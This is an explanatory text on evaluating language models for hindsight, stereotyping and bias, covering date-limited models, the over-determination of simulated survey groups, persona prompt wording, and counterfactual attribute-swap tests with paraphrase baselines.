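Another way to avoid hindsight is to train a model only on text from before a cut-off date. As Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Language Model from 1913*, a modern model that seems to predict a historical outcome may simply be repeating it from its training data. A model with a 1913 cut-off has no later events to repeat. If a researcher prompts it with the assassination of the heir to the Austrian throne, the event is as hypothetical for the model as any other premise, but the researcher can compare its answer with what happened.

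There is still no known correct answer to what would have happened if the assassin had missed, but researchers can put the question to both a modern model and one trained only on text from before a certain date. If only the modern model's answer includes a great European war, hindsight is one possible explanation. Differences in the models' size or training could be another, so the two should otherwise be as similar as possible. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) provides such a pair. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text from before 1931, while its twin has the same design but was trained on the modern web. Another family of models, Ranke-4B, has cut-offs between 1913 and 1946, so a researcher could see after which events an answer changes.

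Keeping later text out is difficult. Talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, which is after its cut-off. Luo and colleagues filtered the 54 billion tokens for TypewriterLM, their 1913 model, more strictly, then tested several date-limited models on historical events. The version of TypewriterLM that was better at recalling dates could describe 20.3% of the events before its cut-off and 0.6% of those after it. The figures for Talkie were 53.3% and 0.9%. Leakage is therefore rare, but TypewriterLM's 0.6% partly reflects its poor recall in general. One of its leaks was the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the researchers traced to a journal whose library record gave only the year of its first volume. They also warn that their test would not detect leaked social values.

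Date-limited models can restate their training text too. According to The Decoder, Talkie predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days by 2026, and answered that a second world war was unlikely. Many well-informed people in 1930 would have agreed about the war, but the liner *Bremen* had already crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929. The steamship prediction therefore looks more like a repetition of older writing about the future than reasoning from the world of 1930.

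An early cut-off does not remove stereotypes. Training data that ends in 1930 may contain nothing about decolonisation, but it includes a great deal of writing by people who thought empires were natural. The title of Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) describes the model Talkie as exclusionary, racist and sexist. The article covers an analysis by Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack, who found serious historical and methodological distortions. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* adds that Talkie's developers did not publish enough evidence for others to reproduce their forecasting experiment.

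Most of that text is in English and comes from a few libraries. Harvard's collections supplied 97.7% of TypewriterLM's text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of Classical Chinese with a knowledge cut-off, is a step towards other perspectives. For now, large modern models write better period prose than Talkie. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 on the writing tasks, and Talkie scored 32.9. Talkie does better when models are measured by the probability they assign to real period text. On fill-in questions, it gave the real answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin.

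### A colony that was never colonised

No study appears to have directly measured stereotypes in alternative histories written by language models. WhatIfBench includes historical questions but grades the reasoning, and the published examples are mostly anecdotes. *Distilling Instruction-following Abilities of Large Language Models with Task-aware Curriculum Planning* (2024) includes several small models' answers to the question of what would have happened if Columbus had not discovered the Americas. One answer drifts from the premise and ends by explaining how his discovery led to the slave trade. Another recommends listening to Indigenous peoples instead of answering the question. Neither answer shows what the model assumes about the people who would have remained uncolonised.

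One familiar answer to the question "What if Britain had never colonised India?" is that India would have stayed divided among warring kingdoms, without railways or modern schools, until another European power took over. An equally familiar answer is that India would have kept its Mughal wealth and become a superpower. Both answers give hundreds of millions of people a single fate and leave out the steps that lead to it.

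An answer that reasons from the premise that India was never colonised has to specify what changed. The East India Company might have lost the Battle of Plassey in 1757 and gone on trading, or no European power might ever have held territory in India. The answer also has to describe India accurately at the time of the change. In 1757, Mughal authority was shrinking, the Marathas were expanding and Bengal was exporting cotton cloth. The answer then has to give a cause for each development that follows.

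| Part of the answer | Restating a familiar narrative | Reasoning from the premise |
|---|---|---|
| The change | Britain is simply absent | A dated event, with a decision about whether trade continues |
| Railways | They never arrive | Rulers or investors build them, as in Japan and Siam, or the answer explains why not |
| Who acts | Europeans, or one great emperor | Indian rulers, merchants, weavers and soldiers, with reasons for what they do |
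| The twentieth century | Gandhi still leads a struggle against British rule | Events that depended on British rule disappear |
| Confidence | One certain outcome | The weakest steps are marked as such |

The answer to a what-if question can depend on which account of the past it starts from. One question in the Chronologic test is how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A colonial government report of 1882 gives him much of the credit. The Indian historian Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had taken the lead, and that Hindu College opened long before Macaulay's memorandum. An answer that India would have had no Western education without the British follows the 1882 account. Basu's evidence weakens that answer but doesn't settle the question, because the college opened while the East India Company ruled Bengal.

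The wording of a single answer cannot show how the model produced it, since a model might copy every entry in the right-hand column from a good essay. Changing the question is more informative. If the premise is changed so that British rule ends in 1857 instead of never beginning, India already has railways, because the first passenger line opened in 1853. If the model still writes that they never arrived, it has not used the new premise. A researcher could also ask the same question about Burma, Vietnam and the Congo. Some similarity between the answers is reasonable, but if the same paragraphs come back with new place names, the model is filling in a template.

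Siam was never a European colony, so its history provides a rough check on a model's predictions about a country left unconquered. A researcher could describe Siam as it was in 1850 without naming it, and ask the model how the country would develop if no European power conquered it. Siam kept its monarchy, reformed its government and opened a railway in the 1890s. If the model predicts collapse for the unnamed country but describes those reforms when given the name, it has relied on a general expectation in the first case and recalled Siam's history in the second. The researcher should also ask the model to guess the country, since a model that recognises Siam can recall its history without being given the name.

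As with the women pilots, a researcher has to compare groups to tell a stereotype from a general expectation, which in this case is that weak kingdoms between two empires fall. The researcher could replace the Asian names with European ones, keep every fact in the description, and run both versions many times in more than one language. If the European kingdom reforms and the Asian one collapses, the facts in the description cannot explain the difference.

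## Whether simulated groups differ more than real ones

Pollsters regularly survey groups such as liberals and conservatives, or Hindus and atheists. When researchers use a persona prompt to make a model answer as a member of one of these groups, they can therefore check whether it exaggerates, shrinks or omits the real differences between them. They can't do this for the people of an India that Britain never colonised, because nobody can survey them. Errors in simulating groups also matter for what-if questions about individuals. For example, when asked how a liberal customer would feel about her bank if she were a conservative, a model that ties trust in banks too closely to politics will change its answer too much.

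### How to measure exaggeration

Over-determination means treating group membership as a stronger predictor of people's answers than it really is. Flattening means showing too little difference between groups, or too little variety within one. To measure over-determination, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, introduced a stereotyping index. It uses a standard statistic called η² (eta-squared), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

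index = η²(model) − η²(people).

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. In a survey, 60% of one group and 40% of the other say yes. The overall average is 0.5 and each group is 0.1 away from it, so the variation between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The total variation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and group membership explains 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 0.04 of it. If a model predicts that 90% of one group and 10% of the other say yes, the variation between groups is 0.4² = 0.16, and group membership explains 0.16 ÷ 0.25 = 0.64 of the total. The index is the difference between the two shares, 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60.

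| | Yes, group A | Yes, group B | Yes overall | Share that group explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.04 |
| Model | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.64 |

The overall result is 50% in both rows, so a researcher who compared only the totals would find nothing wrong.

The index is easy to misread because it squares differences. The gap between the groups grew fourfold, from 20 points to 80, but the share grew sixteenfold. The index also ignores direction, so a model that put group A at 10% and group B at 90% would score 0.60 as well. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) describes earlier analyses in which simulated data sometimes reversed the direction of the link between a trait and an answer.

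A high index can also result from too little variety within groups. Suppose two groups average 5.2 and 4.8 on a ten-point scale, both in a survey and in a simulation. The variance between them is 0.2² = 0.04. If real members of each group vary with a standard deviation of 2, group membership explains about 1% of the total variance. If simulated members vary with a standard deviation of only 0.2, it explains 50%. The index is then 0.49, even though the model reproduces the gap between the groups exactly. Over-determination is the opposite of flattening between groups, but it often occurs alongside flattening within them, which Wang and colleagues found in their persona study.

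### Four models and two surveys

Chen and colleagues took 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries in the version they used. For each question, they drew about 100 real participants and described each one to four models. The American profiles listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The researchers asked the models to predict the person's answer in one prompt and to give the probability of each possible answer in the other, and they ran every prompt twice.

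They also compared the models with a simple lookup of what people with the same traits usually say. Traits never fully determine opinions, so without this baseline nobody can say whether 59% accuracy is poor or close to the best possible. For an American, the lookup gives the most common answer among people with the same education, race, sex and political views. If there are fewer than 20 such people, it uses education and race alone. The researchers built the lookup from half of the survey's participants and tested it on the other half.

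The table shows the results when the models gave single answers. The index is the median over many combinations of question and trait.

| | Correct, US survey | Index, US survey | Correct, world survey | Index, world survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 58.9% | – | 38.8% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 0.048 | 17.0% | 0.087 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 0.081 | 23.6% | 0.107 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 49.6% | 0.026 | 17.9% | 0.030 |
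| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 56.9% | 0.051 | 24.9% | 0.136 |

No model beat the lookup on either survey, but logistic regression, a standard statistical method, beat it on the American survey, with 62.2%. Many of the world survey's questions use ten-point scales, which make an exact match difficult, but no model beat the lookup even when near misses received credit. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a similar result from other researchers, in which a purely statistical model matched the best simulated respondents.

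The largest exaggerations involved politics. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political groups. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's answers on whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, compared with 60–69% in the models' answers.

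Larger models were no better. When the models gave single answers, Sonnet had a higher index than Haiku on both surveys, and the larger Llama had a higher index than the smaller one. But the overall distribution of answers was often close to the real one. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between the simulated and real distributions on a scale where 0 means identical percentages and 1 means no overlap. On the American survey, the distance was 0.056–0.090 when models gave single answers and 0.011–0.023 when they gave probabilities.

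A company or campaign that relied on the simulated groups could draw badly wrong conclusions. With single answers, Sonnet's gap between the most and least supportive groups was typically 2.3 times the real gap on the American survey and 2.5 times on the world survey. The group most supportive in its answers was the wrong one in 50% of cases on the American survey and 72% on the world survey. In one case, education groups were 74 points apart in a model's answers on the government's responsibility for people's welfare, when the real gap was less than 5 points.

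### Exaggeration that the method may add

Even a well-informed forecaster can get a high index when asked for a single answer. If 60% of one group and 40% of another would say yes, the best guess is yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second. Group membership then explains all of the variation and the index is 0.96, even though the forecaster has no false beliefs about either group. The lookup has the same problem because it gives everyone with the same traits the same answer.

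Asking for probabilities solves this problem, since the forecaster can reply 60% and 40%. With that prompt, the median index for the larger Llama on the world survey fell from 0.136 to 0.054, but for Sonnet on the American survey it rose from 0.081 to 0.104. The result for banks is also hard to explain as good guessing. If "only some" confidence is the most common answer in every political group, as seems likely, the best guess is the same for everyone and the answers should not vary with political views.

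Small samples can also exaggerate the differences between groups. If 100 people fall into seven political groups and their answers have nothing to do with politics, political views will still seem to explain about 6% of the variation by chance, or 3% if two runs of each prompt count as separate answers. This effect is almost absent from the human figures, which are based on thousands of responses. Chen and colleagues describe no correction for it. Their median indices are low enough that it could account for part of them, but it is too small to explain the difference between 1.5% and 67%.

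Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built a much larger sample of 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey, with 500 from each of 28 countries. The personas included personal values as well as demographic traits. They had two models answer 15 attitude questions as each persona, then compared the answers with those of the real participant.

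| Variation that the persona explains | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a share of that source's own variation | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| In units of the variation among people | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |

Measuring both models in human units separates the over-determination due to larger differences between personas from that due to a narrower spread of answers. Both models exaggerated the differences, with the persona producing 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini's total variation was also only about 64% of the human figure (0.468 ÷ 0.731), compared with about 89% for Gemini. This narrower spread is why GPT-5-mini looks worse than Gemini in the top row and better in the bottom one.

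The simulated answers were more typical of a profile than real people's answers were. They correlated with the expected answer for the profile at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. Their correlation with the answers of the specific person described was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Asking the same persona repeatedly did not make up for the missing variation, because its answers varied only 12% as much as real people's answers vary around the expected answer for their profile.

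The models seemed to pick out whichever part of the persona was closest in meaning to the question. Personal values accounted for about a third of the persona's power to predict people's answers, more than half for Gemini's answers and about 70% for GPT-5-mini's. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential attribute for each question, the next one took its place in 13 of the 15 cases. A model might therefore base its answer to a question about immigration almost entirely on how much the persona values tradition, even if the real person thinks mainly about their immigrant neighbours.

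### A model that hardly reacts to identity

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found nearly the opposite in Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The study used Pew survey results for 169 groups that combine two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18–29. Robbani measured the probabilities the model assigned to answer letters such as A, B and C, rather than having it write an answer.

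Replacing the whole identity in the prompt brought the prediction closer to the new group's real answers by about 0.004, which is under 2% of the average prediction error of 0.37. In one example, two age groups differed by 11 points in reality but by 1.7 in the model's predictions. A post-trained version of the model reacted slightly more. Replacing the identity moved its predictions by 3.9% of the error on average, and by 9.9% for groups that combined race with political ideology.

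The model had some information about the groups despite the weak response. A model represents the text of a prompt internally as long lists of numbers. Robbani compared the distances between groups' real answers with the distances between their internal representations in the model. For example, the two sets of distances agree if Democrats of two age groups answer alike in the survey and also have similar representations. The best rank correlations were about 0.6, even after correcting for a search of more than a thousand places in the model. They were weakest, at 0.21–0.32, for groups that combined race with religion.

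Robbani then trained a simple program to predict a group's answers from one small part of Mistral-7B's internal representation. These predictions were 21–31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers. Other results in the study make this only limited evidence that the model encodes how groups differ without using that information in its answers. Predicting each group's answers from the average of the other groups' real answers was more accurate than any prediction from inside the model. The program also recovered almost nothing about which groups would agree most with a particular question. The internal map matched real differences averaged over hundreds of questions, but for five of the six types of group it matched them less well once the prompt contained a survey question.

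### Model, prompt or measure

Chen and colleagues found models that react far too much to identity, while Robbani found one that hardly reacts. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures, any of which could explain part of the conflict.

Mistral-7B is much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the smallest model that Chen and colleagues tested also had the lowest index, low enough that chance could explain much of it. Perhaps small models react weakly to identity and larger ones too strongly. But neither study varied model size while keeping training and everything else the same.

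The prompts differed in the traits they named. Chen and colleagues always included political views and party in their American profiles, and they instructed the model to rely only on the profile. Robbani's prompts named two traits, and the effect depended on which two. In the original Mistral-7B, a new identity moved predictions by 9.2% of the error for groups defined by race and ideology, but by only 1.0% for groups defined by education and income. A study that focuses on politics will therefore find stronger reactions in the same model than one that focuses on education.

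The measures also divide by different quantities. Suppose the simulated averages in the ten-point example were 8.2 and 7.8 instead of 5.2 and 4.8. The index would still be 0.49, but replacing the identity would move the answer by 0.4 points, which is 13% of an error of 3 points. The simulation would look heavily over-determined on the index, even though identity would seem to matter fairly little on the other measure.

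The results also depend on how researchers obtain the answers. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) measured the probabilities that Llama 3.3 70B assigned to the answer letters. In 88% of cases, the model gave a single option more than 99.9%, and its distributions were further from real ones than random answers were. When Chen and colleagues asked the same model to write out the probabilities, the overall results on the American survey were close to the real ones. Robbani acknowledges that the probabilities assigned to answer letters may not reflect what a model would write.

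A single model given a single prompt can also exaggerate some group differences and miss others. Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked GPT-4o-mini to distribute 1,000 imaginary respondents over the possible answers. It missed Hispanic Americans' distinct answers on job worries, but exaggerated by a factor of 2.5 how far people earning $100,000 or more differ from the national average on money worries. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found similarly mixed results with American data from the World Values Survey. Adding a persona hardly changed the accuracy of two models on most questions, but it distorted the results for a few questions and for under-represented groups.

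An average over many questions can therefore hide large exaggerations on a few of them. Robbani reports averages, while the 67% for banks is among the most extreme results in Chen and colleagues' study, whose medians are much lower, so the conflict is smaller than it first appears. None of these studies applied both measures to the same answers, so it is not known how much each explanation contributes. Researchers could help separate the explanations by running Mistral-7B and Claude on the same questions and recording both written answers and, where the model's developer makes them available, letter probabilities.

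### Which groups models simulate worst

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers and choices into one benchmark and tested 45 models. A score of 100 means the model's percentages match people's exactly, and 0 means they are no better than giving every option the same share. If people split 70 to 30, equal shares would be 20 points off. A model that predicted 62 to 38 would be 8 points off and score about 60, because it removed 60% of the error. The actual formula divides the model's error by the average error of equal shares across a whole dataset. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below 0.

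Hu and colleagues scored the leading models on the same questions twice, once for the general population and once for a group with a particular trait. Naming the trait usually lowered the score.

| Trait in the prompt | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Education | −2.55 |
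| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

The researchers picked questions on which groups differed most, so the losses would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. The score also doesn't distinguish exaggerating group differences from ignoring them. A model would lose points if it made every devout person oppose divorce, but also if it answered for devout people exactly as for everyone else.

Larger models scored better on SimBench. This does not necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues, because SimBench measures how accurately a model predicts percentages, while the stereotyping index measures how closely answers follow a trait. A larger model can predict overall opinion more accurately and still exaggerate how closely those opinions follow a trait. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found a similar pattern with combined traits. GPT-5.5's error was 34–38% lower than GPT-4o-mini's on the same data,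 but it dropped traits about as often.

SimBench also found that post-trained assistants did up to 40 points better than the same models before post-training on questions where most people agree, but worse on questions where people disagree most. This would be expected if post-training teaches a model to give one good answer instead of a range of human ones. However, Hu and colleagues measured the original models by the probabilities they gave to answer letters and asked the assistants to write percentages, so the difference in method may explain part of the gap.

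### People with several traits

When given two traits, the models that Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested mostly used only one. Adding a third helped little, and usually at most two of the three shaped the answer. The sum of the errors for all three traits was the best match for a model's actual error in only 7.8–10.0% of cases, compared with about 67% for a model that combined the traits perfectly.

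When a prompt named two traits but the model's answers reflected only one, it was the trait with the larger real effect on opinion in 53–58% of cases, barely above the 50–52% expected by chance. GPT-4o-mini was especially likely to drop minority identities. Its answers reflected the labels Black, Hispanic, Asian, atheist and Jewish 19–23 percentage points less often than their real influence warranted, and White 16 points more often. Its answers for a Black woman with a high income may therefore mainly reflect her income.

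Changing the order of the traits made little difference, and the pattern was the same whether models played one person at a time, divided 1,000 respondents among the answers or gave a probability for each answer letter. Unusual combinations of traits, such as Republican atheists, were no harder for the models than common ones. They seemed harder at first only because surveys include few such people, which makes the real percentages unreliable.

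Simple addition works much better with figures from a survey. Suppose 50% of the population supports a policy, along with 60% of one group and 45% of another. The estimate for people who belong to both groups is 60 + 45 − 50 = 55%. With survey figures for the single traits, this method put about 6% of answers in the wrong place on average, compared with 24% for GPT-4o-mini's direct answers for the combined groups. Adding up the model's own single-trait answers didn't help, because those were already inaccurate.

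These results concern average opinions in American surveys, and the personas had at most three traits. Adding detail to the personas may not solve the problem, since a few attributes still dominated the answers in Suchecki and Florès's study, which used fuller personas.

### How to word a persona

Lutz and colleagues compared nine ways to write a persona prompt, combining three formats with three ways of indicating race and gender. A prompt could address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask it to think of such a person, or present the traits as answers in an interview. It could indicate race and gender with an ordinary description, a list of each trait with its category, or only a title and surname, such as Ms. Garcia. Five models then wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 groups and answered 100 survey questions for eight of them.

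Names and the interview format led to fewer stereotypes in the self-descriptions. The researchers measured stereotypes by counting words that appeared significantly more often for a group than for White people or men, such as "resilience" and "strength" for Black personas and "heritage" for most non-White groups. When prompted in English to think of a Hispanic woman or man, one model wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in another language. In the interview format, it wrote all of them in English.

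Lutz and colleagues judged simulated self-descriptions by the rule that race and gender alone should not make them recognisably different. They had no self-descriptions by real people for comparison. For the survey questions, they compared the models' answers with real people's, and the effects were smaller. For the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the interview format reduced the average distance between simulated and real answers from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt stated the traits. When the prompt used names instead, the distance stayed at about 0.14 in every format. Random answers had a distance of 0.25.

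Names made the descriptions less stereotyped without bringing this model's answers closer to the group's real opinions. One explanation is that a surname conveys less about identity, so the model reacts less to it. Models also misread some names, describing a Mr. Jeanbaptiste, whose surname the researchers had chosen to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. A researcher who wants accurate group differences should therefore check a new wording against survey data, even if its output looks less stereotyped.

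### Caricature in open-ended text

Survey scores can't show whether a persona turns every topic into a discussion of its identity. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced a test for this, which Lamia and colleagues later adapted to accounts of news events. In both versions, a text counts as a caricature only if the persona is recognisable and exaggerated, because a farmer, for example, may have good reason to answer a question about rainfall differently from other people.

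The test starts with what a persona writes on a topic, such as a nonbinary person writing about computers. It compares this with what an unspecified "person" writes on the same topic, and with what the persona writes when the prompt gives no topic. Cheng and colleagues score exaggeration only if a program can first pick out the persona's answers on the topic.

The scale runs from language typical of the topic to language typical of the persona. Say the unspecified person's answer scores −0.2 on this scale, the persona's text without a topic scores 0.6, and the persona's answer on the topic scores 0.4. The exaggeration score is

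(0.4 − (−0.2)) ÷ (0.6 − (−0.2)) = 0.75.

A score of 0 means the persona's answer is as focused on the topic as the unspecified person's, and 1 means it resembles what the persona writes when given no topic. With GPT-4, caricature was most likely for political and marginalised groups and for general, uncontroversial topics. When asked about computers and electronics, the simulated nonbinary person wrote about identity and activism, while the unspecified person wrote about computers.

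CoMPosT uses no human baseline, which is the main difference from the stereotyping index. If real nonbinary people often brought up identity when discussing computers, a faithful simulation would still get a high caricature score. The score also depends on what the model writes for an unspecified person, who tends to be Western, White and male. A model could also give every persona sober, relevant reasons for or against a policy and still put support at 90% in one group and 10% in another. Its language might pass the caricature test, but its stereotyping index would be high if the real groups differed little.

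The two approaches can be combined for what-if questions about a person. A researcher could ask a model what a sighted lawyer would think of a new tax if she had been born blind. The researcher could then ask for the view of a lawyer with no other details given, and for a blind person's general self-description. If the what-if answer is closer to the self-description than to the lawyer's view of the tax, the model has focused on blindness instead of the tax. The researcher could then compare the model's answer with those of real blind lawyers to see whether they mention their sight as often.

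## What changes when one trait in a text is swapped

An attribute swap compares a model's outputs with each other, so it needs no survey. A tester might ask a model many times how a mining town would have fared if its mayor, Helen Price, had kept the pit open, then repeat the question just as often, changing only the name to Henry Price. If the town prospers more often in the answers about Henry, the mayor's name affects the answer.

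Comparing average scores can miss differences between groups. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019), an early study of this kind, used the Wasserstein distance to compare how positive or negative generated texts were. This distance is the average amount by which one set of scores would have to move to match another. If two texts about one group both score 0.5, and two texts about another group score 0.2 and 0.8, both averages are 0.5 but the distance is 0.3.

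### Reusing the random draws

Two outputs can differ even when the swapped trait has no effect, because a model samples its words at random. Say a model gives 60% of its stories about sea captains a happy ending, whatever the captain's name. If it writes many pairs of stories, each with one about Lyra and one about Maeve, the endings will differ in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the pairs. With hundreds of stories per name, the shares of happy endings would be nearly equal, so the tester would see that the name doesn't matter. But the tester still couldn't tell from those shares how a particular story would have changed.

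To find that out, Chatzi and colleagues reuse the random numbers from the first run. In symbols, their sampler's rule is

chosen token = the token t with the highest value of ln p(t) + u(t),

where p(t) is the token's probability and u(t) is its random draw from the Gumbel distribution. Suppose only two words are possible, A and B, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a swap earlier in the text changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. If the draws were 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, the totals are as follows.

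| | Word A | Word B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | ln 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.01 | ln 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.62 | A |
| After the swap | ln 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.14 | ln 0.3 + 0.3 = −0.90 | A |

The choice is still A after the swap, as it would be with any draws that originally favoured A, because the swap raises A's total and lowers B's. If the first run had chosen B, the swap would change the choice to A a quarter of the time, which lowers B's share from 40% to 30%. Only 10% of pairs differ, all because of the swap. With fresh draws for the second run, 46% of pairs would differ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7), mostly by chance.

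Under this rule, another word can replace the original only if the swap multiplied its probability by a larger factor than the original word's. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability. They illustrate it with a story by Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and loses everything. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh random draws, the new story departed from the old one after a few words. With the original draws, the opening stayed nearly the same, but Maeve then wished for her lost love to return, and he did.

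The captain also got her lost love back when the researchers kept the name Lyra and only changed "sea" to "blue", so the romance in Maeve's story may not have come from her name. When they renamed the ship, a rival captain appeared and defeated her. Reusing the random draws removes the effect of chance, but the model still reacts to small changes in wording that have nothing to do with the trait.

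Inverse transform sampling, another sampler that matches a model's probabilities, can give a different result from the Gumbel rule. It lines up the words in a fixed order, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, and picks the word where a random number between 0 and 1 falls. Suppose a model gives "nurse" 20%, "teacher" 50% and "lawyer" 30%. A random number of 0.65 picks "teacher", whose stretch runs from 0.2 to 0.7. If a swap rules out "nurse" and the other two words keep their relative odds, "teacher" now runs from 0 to 0.625, so the same number picks "lawyer". The Gumbel rule would keep "teacher", which had already scored higher than "lawyer". Ordinary runs can't show which answer is right, however many there are, because both samplers pick words with the same probabilities. When Chatzi and colleagues tried both on Llama 3, the Gumbel rule kept the new texts closer to the originals.

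### Fictional census records

Chatzi and colleagues used the method to look for bias in census data that two language models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, invented. They asked each model three times for records of 50 fictional people, which yielded 114 usable records from Llama and 158 from Ministral. They then changed the sex or race in each record and had the model regenerate the text that followed, reusing the original random draws.

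In the records Llama generated, men and women had equal median incomes. Yet when Chatzi and colleagues changed men to women in these records, most of their incomes stayed the same or fell, and when they changed women to men, most stayed the same or rose. Both the direct and total effects showed this pattern, though the total effect varied more. The researchers call both effects moderate.

Medians can be equal despite this pattern because a median depends only on the middle of the list. If five men earn 45,000, 55,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 95,000, and five women earn 40,000, 50,000, 60,000, 70,000 and 80,000, both medians are 60,000, although the men earn more at every other rank.

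In Ministral's records, American Indian and Native Hawaiian people had more education when the researchers changed their race to any other, and Asian Americans had less. Changing Asian Americans to Black Americans also shifted their jobs from science and technology towards the humanities.

This is thin evidence about language models in general. Both models are small and date from 2024. Each wrote its records in only three lists, and an earlier record in a list can influence a later one, so 114 records carry less information than 114 separate answers would. The researchers also don't report testing the census records with edits that should make no difference, like the change from "sea" to "blue" in the captain's story. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the change in an individual record is specific to sex or race.

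### Comparing a swap with a harmless edit

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions about patients to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers. Paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%, or about seven fewer answers. Without the paraphrase comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like strong evidence of gender bias.

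Yang and colleagues propose comparing every swap with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. For each prompt, they measure how far the swap and the paraphrase each move the model's answer probabilities. They subtract the paraphrase's shift from the swap's and test whether the average difference is above zero.

Applying this to earlier work removed most of the reported effects. One study had concluded that models' treatment decisions were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. In the new analysis, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone could produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. Another study had found racial differences in recommendations for pain treatment. When Yang and colleagues repeated it, they found five significant differences, but for four of them a harmless edit also had a significant effect.

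The size of a change can still be a poor guide to bias. Suppose a swap and a paraphrase both move the probability of "surgeon" by 5 points on average. If the paraphrase raises it as often as it lowers it, while changing "he" to "she" lowers it every time, only the swap shows a bias. Yang and colleagues therefore also test whether changes go in a particular direction. Even with paraphrases as the baseline, this test found clear gender bias when a model inferred people's occupations from short biographies.

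Counting changed answers also misses shifts in probability. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer is still "yes", but the probability of "no" has tripled.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) offers a more general test for open-ended answers. The test samples many answers to each version of a prompt and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates how far the answers as a group have shifted and a p-value, the probability of a shift at least that large if the edit had no effect. A tester who reports only shifts with p-values below 5% will wrongly flag at most about 5% of edits that have no effect.

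That guarantee covers only the randomness of sampling. With enough samples, the test will also detect the effect of a paraphrase, so a tester still needs harmless edits for comparison. The test also needs embeddings that place two answers close together whenever people would judge them similar. An embedding that captures a story's plot but not its tone could miss an important change in tone.

### Bedtime stories for sons and daughters

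The largest recent swap test of long texts used children's stories. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models for short bedtime stories for a daughter or a son. Each prompt also named one of 12 storytellers, such as a grandmother or an uncle, and one of 35 countries as the family's origin. The study requested five stories from each model for every combination and kept 62,873 after removing refusals and failed outputs.

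They then counted words from published dictionaries of agency (initiative and independence) and communion (warmth and cooperation). The table gives matches per 1,000 words. The percentages compare stories for sons with stories for daughters from the same model, storyteller and country, so they differ slightly from percentages calculated from the raw rates.

| Type of word | For daughters | For sons | Difference for sons |
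|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% |

Words about careers were more than twice as common in stories for sons, but there were only 320 of them in the whole collection.

A 150-word story for a son has about 5.2 agency words, compared with 4.8 for a daughter, a difference too small for a parent to notice after reading one of each. A small test could easily mislead, because across GPT-4.1's five sets of stories, agency words were sometimes slightly more common for sons and sometimes for daughters.

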